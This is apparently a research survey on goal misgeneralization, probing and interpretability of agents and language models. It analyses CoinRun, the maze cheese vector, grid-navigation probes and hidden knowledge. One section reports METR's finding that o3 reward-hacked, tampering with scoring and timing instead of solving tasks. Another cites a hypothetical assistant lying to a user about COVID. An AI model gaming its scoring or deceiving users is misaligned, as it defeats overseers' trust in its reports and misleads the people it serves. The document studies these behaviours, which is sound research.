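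In another of their experiments, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Hermann and Lampinen's image networks also favoured colour over shape when both predicted the label. Training on a yellow line doesn't determine whether the gem or the red line is the correct choice, so going to the gem is misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines.

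### What the actor and the critic had learned

Langosco and colleagues used an *actor-critic* method, which trains two components together. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates V(s), the reward that the agent can still expect from state s. In a simple version of the method, training makes an action more likely if

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

is positive, where r is the immediate reward, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The actor therefore learns partly from the critic's estimates. All the reward in CoinRun comes from the coin, so the critic is a natural place to look for the intended goal.

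Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic responded to by comparing its average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also computed how sensitive the output was to each part of an image, and found it at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin.

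This comparison tests whether the critic uses the coin, because it changes the input and measures the output, and it showed no such use. The result is an average, though, so increases for some images could have cancelled decreases for others. The critic also had little reason to learn to distinguish the coin from the wall, because the end of the level always had both in training.

The critic's estimates suggest that the agent should go to the wall and stay there. To test whether the actor would do so, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

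The actor and critic can differ because training never tested them on the far side of the wall. In training, the agent always had to move right to reach the wall, so the critic's estimates never trained the actor to stop there. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic.

The critic's output therefore doesn't reliably show the actor's goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. Finding the coin's value in such a critic would show that one component used the coin, but the actor might still run past it. In the actual CoinRun experiment, neither component had learned to value the coin as intended.

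### Cheese and corners in a maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these networks, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. At test time it could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

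Mini and colleagues analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged at a *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A logistic regression using three distances, including the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line in the image, even after controlling for the number of steps to it.

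They then searched a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid over the maze. By eye, they found 11 channels with positive activations where the cheese was. They could easily read the cheese's position from a single channel without fitting a probe.

To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, although they also carry other information that affects it. The 40% figure probably understates the effect, because a new cheese position doesn't always require a different turn at the decision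 square.

Mini and colleagues also redirected the agent with a smaller edit. When they set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The agent was harder to redirect to places far from the path to the top-right corner.

They measured success by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target,

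(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability of taking the i-th step. In mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.65, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a single deviation only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

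In a third intervention, they computed the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a set of 100 mazes, and it often behaved as though the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the network was already responding to the cheese as strongly as it could. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

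This is the strongest evidence in these studies that an agent uses its representation of the intended goal. The network represents the position of the cheese, and changing that representation changes where the agent goes. So when the agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese, the intended goal is more likely outweighed than ignored. The training conditions may help explain the difference from CoinRun, because the cheese moved around within a small region while the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were more likely to go to the cheese at test time when this region was larger during training.

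### Decoding a language model's map and plan

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that had to reach a goal square in a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes with only one route. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference.

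Objects that looked like goals sometimes misled the model. It always fetched the key and reached the goal when a door blocked the route, but it also picked up the key in 17% of attempts when there was no door and the key was useless. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of attempts, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games.

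A model may make a wrong move because it isn't pursuing the goal, or because it is pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of the grid. To separate these explanations, Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the map. They trained probes to predict what was in a square from the square's coordinates and the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units was right for about 70% of squares. It located the agent and the goal to within two steps on average, even in the largest grids, but it identified walls poorly.

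A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the 11 × 11 grids, where the larger probe had its best result, 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the linear probe's failure is weak evidence about the encoding because the probe was poorly suited to the task. It adds a term computed from the activations to one computed from the square's coordinates, so moving from one square to another changes its score for "goal" relative to "open" by the same amount in every grid, wherever the goal is.

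They next worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves:

| Grid size | Best on the true map | Best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

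On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, but about 87% were optimal on the true map, so the first figure is not strong evidence that the model used the decoded map. The last column is more informative because a false map can explain a move that the true map cannot. Its average is 57.9%, which Arghal and colleagues take to mean that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

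Some of these matches must be coincidences, because there are only four moves and in an open grid two are often equally good. In the mazes with a single route, only 37.4% of wrong moves fitted the decoded map. Considering up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal explained more of the moves, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

To look for a plan, Arghal and colleagues trained another kind of probe to predict the next ten moves at once. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model's reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for independent random guesses. The random baseline is easy to beat because real routes often continue in the same direction for several steps.

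After the reasoning, the map became harder to decode and the next move became easier to decode. By then the model gave its selected move a probability close to 1, so a probe that predicts that move only two-thirds of the time misses information the network clearly has.

These results show that a rough map and part of a plan can be decoded, but not that the model uses them in the form the probes found. Arghal and colleagues also tried transplanting activations from grids with the agent or goal in a different place. Changing one layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. The transplant had an effect only when they changed all the layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the move. Changing every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so its effect is weak evidence about the decoded map.

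### Correct probe, wrong answer

Questions with known answers allow a direct comparison between what a probe can decode and what a model answers. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, used questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted a linear probe to activations from commonsense questions and applied it unchanged to the others. The gap is

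Δ = probe accuracy − answer accuracy,

with both accuracies measured on the same items. On 80 items that contradicted common sense, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The models' own Yes/No answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. The gap was about 50 percentage points and did not shrink in larger models.

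Ding and Zhang checked that the result didn't depend on choosing the best layer. Probes at two layers fixed in advance were still more than 91.9% accurate. Probes fitted to shuffled labels did about 30 to 36 points worse than those fitted to the real labels.

A more serious problem is that the form of the question partly predicted the correct answer. The data paired questions about whether one thing causes another with questions about the reverse, so the probe may have recognized which kind of question it was reading. Ding and Zhang acknowledge this and rely mainly on stricter controls, including six types of item that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations.

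On these six types, one 14-billion-parameter model and its probe were both right every time. This control supports the claim that causal direction is decodable, but it shows no gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. When Ding and Zhang left two of the types out of the probe's fitting data, the probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered correctly. In a smaller control, with 20 items per condition and varied causal wording, the probe was always right and the model was right about half the time. The gap seems to depend heavily on the type of item.

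They also tested whether one model used the direction they had found, which was fitted to the differences between the activations for paired questions. Removing it cut the difference between the model's outputs for such pairs by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. However, removing any direction fitted to those differences should make the pairs more alike, whatever the direction represents. A method designed to erase all linearly decodable information about the label cut the difference by only 21.6%, so most of the larger effect may come from something other than the correct answer, such as the wording of the question.

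Pushing the activations along the probe's direction didn't reliably change the answers, but replacing the whole late-layer activation did. On 42 items the model had answered wrongly, swapping in the activation from a matching commonsense item raised accuracy from 0% to 57.1%, well above the controls. This shows that the late activations affect the answer, as one would expect so near the output, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction does.

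The format of the question also mattered. The same model scored 26.3% when asked to answer Yes or No and 98.8% when asked to choose between two arrows, one from each variable to the other. Its output can evidently reflect causal direction, much as vision-language models followed shape instead of texture when the prompt was reworded. The two formats don't test quite the same thing, because in the smoking example the arrow runs from smoking to cancer whether smoking causes the disease or prevents it.

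### Facts that a model doesn't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied a similar gap in factual knowledge. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and gave every answer a score derived from the model. Knowledge of the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

They calculated K using three *external* scores, which depend only on the model's output probabilities. Two measure how likely the model is to produce the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if K is significantly higher for the internal score than for any external one.

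One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The probability of producing an answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the "True" score in five, and the probe in all eight. As with a shortcut, a misleading association dominated the output, but a better answer could still be decoded.

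Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma and two other models of similar size about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The probe beat every external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The average gain was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

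Gekhman and colleagues found that for 7.2% of the questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was added to the candidates for questions where the model hadn't produced it.

Some of the probe's advantage may come from its training, because Gekhman and colleagues fitted it to labelled answers from other questions, while the external scores involved no such training. The result is still good evidence that information about correct answers is decodable. The study included no interventions on the activations, so it doesn't show whether the models use that information when they produce an answer.

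The "True" score was the best external score in every comparison. The models were therefore better at recognizing a correct answer shown to them than at producing one. In those cases the information did affect an output, but only when the models were asked a different question.

### Models' statements about their own conduct

A researcher can also ask a model whether it did what the user wanted. Most of the examples in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) come from o3, an OpenAI model. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, gave o3 programming tasks with automatic scoring. Sometimes o3 tampered with the scoring instead of solving the problem, which is known as *reward hacking*. In one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program. It wrote one that found and returned the correct result the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled part of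 the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the scoring, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even if every reward in training was correct. Both raise the question of whether the model has information about the intended task. METR asked o3 whether its plan in the timing example matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 out of 10 times. It also seemed aware that it was cheating on many other tasks, but on some it reliably judged that its actions matched the user's intentions.

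A correct "no" from o3, unlike a probe's result, shows that information about the intended task has affected an output. The model can therefore use that information to judge a plan, but it may not have used it to choose the plan.

The answer also does not show that the information was decodable when o3 was choosing what to do. When METR asked its question, the plan was already in the text that o3 was reading, and the model may have recognized the departure only then. Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models recognize correct answers better than they produce them makes this plausible. Researchers can test the timing by applying a probe to activations from the moment of choice. The question may also have prompted the answer, since asking whether a plan was legitimate suggests that it might not be. Asking the same question about honest solutions would test for this. The ten repetitions concern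 a single plan, so they show that the answer was consistent, but not that it holds for other plans.

Some of METR's other evidence comes from before or during the exploits. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 earlier queries and shared some of o3's private reasoning, including the 15 cases the classifier rated most suspicious. The flagged examples contained reasoning about reward hacking, so the exploits were not accidents that o3 explained only afterwards. However, a model can reason about how to exploit the scoring without recognizing that the user wouldn't want it to.

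METR also added instructions to the prompt of one task and ran o3 20 times with each version. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to hack the scoring in most runs. It planned to hack the scoring in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. In the runs with explicit instructions, the input already contained information about the intended task when o3 made its plan. METR cautions that the research scenario was somewhat contrived, so o3 might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real.

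## What the gap implies about an agent's knowledge of a goal

The experiments on classifiers and agents suggest an argument:

1. A probe can decode the feature that defines the intended goal, such as the coin's position, from the agent's activations.
2. When this feature and the shortcut disagree, the agent acts on the shortcut.
3. So the agent knows the intended goal but doesn't pursue it.

The conclusion also requires the premise that an agent knows a goal whenever a probe can decode the feature that defines it. Whether this is true depends on what "knows" means.

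### Four meanings of "knows"

Suppose a probe could locate the coin in the activations of a CoinRun agent that runs past it. Someone who concluded that the agent knows the intended goal could mean any of the following:

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent encodes a fact about the world | The coin is on a ledge in the middle of the level | A probe locates the coin in new levels |
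| It encodes this fact as bearing on reward | Reaching the coin earns points | Changing the coin's position in the activations changes the agent's estimate of future reward |
| It encodes what its designers want | They want the agent to get the coin, wherever it is | A probe predicts the designers' wishes across tasks in which those wishes differ |
| Its choices can draw on what its designers want | The agent can turn back because they want the coin | Changing the encoded wish changes the agent's actions |

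The classifier experiments support the claim about facts. A new last layer can decode the type of bird from the network's features, and the tests on grey backgrounds show that the bird also affects the original network's score. But a network can use information about the bird without encoding that anyone wants it to sort birds.

Waterbirds and CoinRun can't be used to test whether a model knows what its designers want. Fitting a probe requires examples in which the property varies, but the designers want the classifier to label the bird in every image and the agent to reach the coin in every level. A test would need an agent whose training included varied instructions.

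Philosophers disagree about how much a successful probe shows. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke does about fire. On this view, a successful probe is good evidence that a network represents the coin. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every representation is a belief, because different mental states have different standards of correctness. Truth is the standard for a belief but not for a goal, since an agent can aim to hold a coin that it doesn't yet hold. A probe's accuracy measures how well activations match the facts, so it can't by itself identify a goal.

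In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a belief-like representation in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in deciding what to output. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. A probe's success on one task is mainly evidence of accuracy.

Whether an agent uses information also depends on the task. An agent might use the coin's position to time a jump but not to choose a destination. By Harding's criterion, it would then represent the coin only for jumping. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes claims about representation less general and weakens them as explanations. But the restriction helps when the question is whether an agent knows a goal, because the relevant task is choosing what to do.

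An agent can also use information about people's wishes without pursuing them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings in restaurants. When she asks for a video call instead, it tries to change her mind by falsely claiming that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The assistant would need information about her preference to argue against it. So showing that an agent's choices draw on what its designers want doesn't show that it gives their wishes any positive weight.

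### Whether the balanced labels supply the goal

If the shortcut and the intended feature agree in every training example, nothing in the training data indicates which one the designers intended. A new last layer gets this information from the balanced labels, so its success may not be evidence that the original network had it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes a general version of this objection, arguing that probing for a property is no different, in terms of information, from learning the task of predicting it.

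Shah and colleagues have an example that makes the problem concrete. A program learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices. It gives each flight the score

θ_cost · cost + θ_stops · stops + θ_night · night,

where night is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, and her true weights are (−1, −5, −3). But the weights (1, −5, 2) explain her choices equally well:

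| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with true weights | Score with other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: booked | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| First choice: rejected | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| First choice: rejected | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice: booked | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| Second choice: rejected | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice: rejected | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |

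Alice booked the only non-stop flight both times. A program that learned the weights (1, −5, 2) would then favour expensive night flights.

Shah and colleagues count the program as capable of booking the flights Alice wants because changing its three weights would make it do so. But setting the weights to (1, 0, 0) would make it always pick the most expensive flight, and it would be odd to say that the program knew all along that Alice wanted that. Being easy to adjust towards a goal is different from knowing that the goal is the intended one. The same applies to Waterbirds, where training with background labels would have produced a good background classifier.

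The best reply is that the amount of new supervision matters. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on an already trained network, and the result did far better than a whole network trained from scratch on the same labels. The difference must therefore come from what the trained network already contained.

This reply works for the ability to recognize birds, but not for the choice of birds over backgrounds. If a representation has separate directions for the two, a single image in which they disagree is enough in principle to choose between them. Even picking one entry out of 2,048 takes only log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, while the 532 labels in a balanced subset can carry up to 532 bits. Those labels provide little supervision for learning to recognize birds, but more than enough to specify the goal.

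Researchers could learn more by fitting classifiers for the intended goal and for several alternatives whose features are equally easy to decode. If the intended goal needed fewer labels, this would suggest that the network already favoured it. They could also use the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, which measures how much activations improve predictions over a baseline. If the baseline were the facts of each situation, any improvement in predicting what the designers want would have to come from something else in the activations. Finally, they could fit a probe on some tasks and apply it unchanged to a new one, so that no labels from the new task could supply the answer.

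The objection is weaker if the training data include exceptions. In Waterbirds, the labels match the bird in all 240 images where bird and background disagree, so the data do favour the bird over the background. Small variations can also be enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each CoinRun level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

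Sometimes an agent receives evidence of its mistake as it acts. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it often had a partner that followed the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. They then paired the agent with a partner that always chose wrong spheres. The agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, although its input included the negative rewards it was receiving. They did not examine whether the agent's activations connected those rewards to following the partner.

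### An illustrative update

How much should a successful probe change someone's opinion? Consider the hypothesis that a representation informs the agent about what is wanted, and give it a prior probability of 0.30. Suppose a probe would succeed with probability 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.80 if it is false. These numbers are invented, but a high value for the second is reasonable because the coin's position could be decodable for many other reasons. After a success, the probability is

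(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34.

Next, researchers change the representation and the agent's reward estimate shifts accordingly. Suppose this would happen with probability 0.70 if the hypothesis is true and 0.10 if it is false. The probability becomes

(0.337 × 0.70) / (0.337 × 0.70 + 0.663 × 0.10) ≈ 0.78.

Failures would have lowered it:

| Test | Before | After a success | After a failure |
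|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Intervention, after a successful probe | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

With these numbers, a failed probe is more informative than a successful one. Comparing the CoinRun critic's estimates with and without a coin was similar to the intervention, except that it changed the input instead of the activations. The coin had no discernible effect on the estimates.

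The increase to 0.78 depends on a narrow intervention. Replacing everything in a late layer would probably shift the reward estimate whether or not the hypothesis was true. If the probability of a shift when the hypothesis is false were 0.60 instead of 0.10, the result would be only 0.37. The probabilities for the intervention should also account for the probe's success, because researchers may use the probe to decide what to change.

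A shift in the reward estimate most directly supports the claim that the agent encodes the coin as relevant to reward. It supports a claim about the designers' wishes only to the extent that reward reflects them. It also doesn't show that the agent uses this information to choose actions, since an actor can take actions that its critic's estimates don't favor.

### Separating an outweighed goal from an ignored one

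An agent that runs past the coin may give it too little weight or none at all. Suppose it scores each action a by

w_g · G(a) + w_p · P(a),

where G(a) is the progress that the action makes towards the intended goal and P(a) is the progress towards the *proxy*, the unintended goal that the agent pursues. With w_p = 3, the intended goal is outweighed if w_g = 1 and ignored if w_g = 0. Both agents choose the proxy when the two goals lie equally far away in opposite directions, but they differ in other tests:

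| Test | Outweighed goal (w_g = 1) | Ignored goal (w_g = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the proxy, or make it equally close in every direction | The agent pursues the intended goal | It reaches the intended goal only by chance |
| Offer more than three times as much progress towards the intended goal as towards the proxy | The agent switches to the intended goal | It still pursues the proxy |
| Make the intended goal invisible | The agent reaches it less often where it had been pursuing it | Nothing changes |
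| Change the intended goal's representation | Action scores change, even if the chosen action doesn't | Action scores stay the same |

In Shah and colleagues' replication of CoinRun, the agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same average reward when the coin was invisible. This suggests that the agent ignored the coin and collected it only because it was in the way. Langosco and colleagues had found some sign that the coin slightly influenced their agent. The two agents differed in architecture and training, so both results may be correct.

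In Shah and colleagues' game with monsters and shields, the agent trained on short episodes still collected too many shields once the monsters were gone, but fewer than if it had always preferred shields to apples. The absence of monsters therefore seems to have influenced its behavior somewhat.

Researchers can remove the proxy only if they know what it is. In CoinRun, it could be the end wall or moving right, and the agent kept moving right after passing through a permeable wall. Researchers who removed only the wall might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the coin, when its tendency to move right was still outweighing the coin's influence. Unfamiliar conditions can also impair an agent's abilities, so its failure to reach the goal is informative only if it still acts competently.

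### Inferring intention from behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by how an agent would respond if an outcome were guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend its destruction.

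Formally, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as π would have caused it],

where U is the agent's utility. The set must contain no unnecessary outcomes, which excludes side effects. Because an agent may intend an outcome only in some circumstances, the full definition can fix it in those circumstances alone.

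This definition depends on the agent's own beliefs and utility, whereas a second, behavioural definition depends only on whether the agent changes its policy when the outcomes are fixed. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent maximises expected utility under every intervention and changes its policy only for strictly higher utility.

One paper applies the behavioural test to CoinRun. When the coin was directly in front of the agent, it still continued to the end of the level, so the paper concludes that it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with varied coin positions didn't head for the end, which indicates that it did intend to get the coin. The paper didn't check every combination of outcomes, so strictly the result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent's behaviour.

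The test is evidence that the agent doesn't pursue the coin, but it can't show what the agent knows. The agent would continue to the end whether it lacked information about the designers' wishes or had that information and didn't act on it. One failed test also doesn't show that the agent ignores a goal. In the scoring example, guaranteeing a goal that the proxy outweighs wouldn't change the agent's route when the proxy lies in the opposite direction, but it could when the proxy favors neither direction.

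Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call emergency services instead. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. GPT-4 therefore met the behavioural definition of intending the user to seek help.

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention of it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. A probe could help separate these explanations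 by testing whether GPT-4's activations already represented the explosive before the user named it.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that familiar behaviour may be no guide to new conditions. They assume that an agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training and chooses the best one according to its internal model. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. Two models make identical predictions in training but disagree once another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value:

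| | Average benefit in training, both models | Fixed blood pressure, first model | Fixed blood pressure, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Even with more observations from training, an observer couldn't determine which treatment the system would choose for these patients. Bellot and colleagues derive exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision. Ruling one out tends to be easier if the new condition was common in training.

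Ward and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it involves observing the agent under the interventions. It doesn't cover interventions that nobody has tried, and for those a correct account of the agent's internal model would help.

### Whether internals can reveal a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behaviour nor internals can provide an objective measure of an agent's goals. In their view, any measure reflects only how well a chosen model fits the system. One difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal, since a tennis player might aim to win the match or to win it within a certain time. Different systems can also implement the same goal in different ways, and a goal may depend partly on the environment, as when a mouse searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow.

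To support the argument, they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then fitted linear and non-linear probes to predict a network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance.

The experiment is weak evidence against probing an agent's activations. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, in a network with a hidden layer, swapping two hidden units together with their connections reorders the weights without changing the output. A probe on raw weights also has to find a code shared by separately trained networks, whereas the probes discussed here read the activations of a single network as its inputs change. An observer could probably tell the two tasks apart by giving the networks some inputs.

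The conceptual objections are harder to answer. Researchers can partly address the problem of description by comparing specific alternatives, such as getting the coin and moving right, in situations where they require different actions. This can rule out particular goals, but it doesn't identify the agent's one true goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

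If cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, a probe for cheese will succeed even if the network represents only yellowness. To test for cheese itself, researchers would have to add yellow objects that aren't cheese, just as they use balanced backgrounds to test for birds.

Arghal and colleagues offer the best counterexample to the view that a model's internals are uninformative. Their probe correctly labelled between 83% and 99% of true goal squares, depending on grid size, although it often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. However, the text of the grid marked the goal with its own symbol, so the probe may have detected only the symbol's position, not a representation of what the model was supposed to do. A stricter experiment would put several symbols in each grid and vary which one the instructions named as the goal. If a probe could still identify the goal when only the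 instructions changed, the model would have to encode what the instructions asked for as well as where things were.
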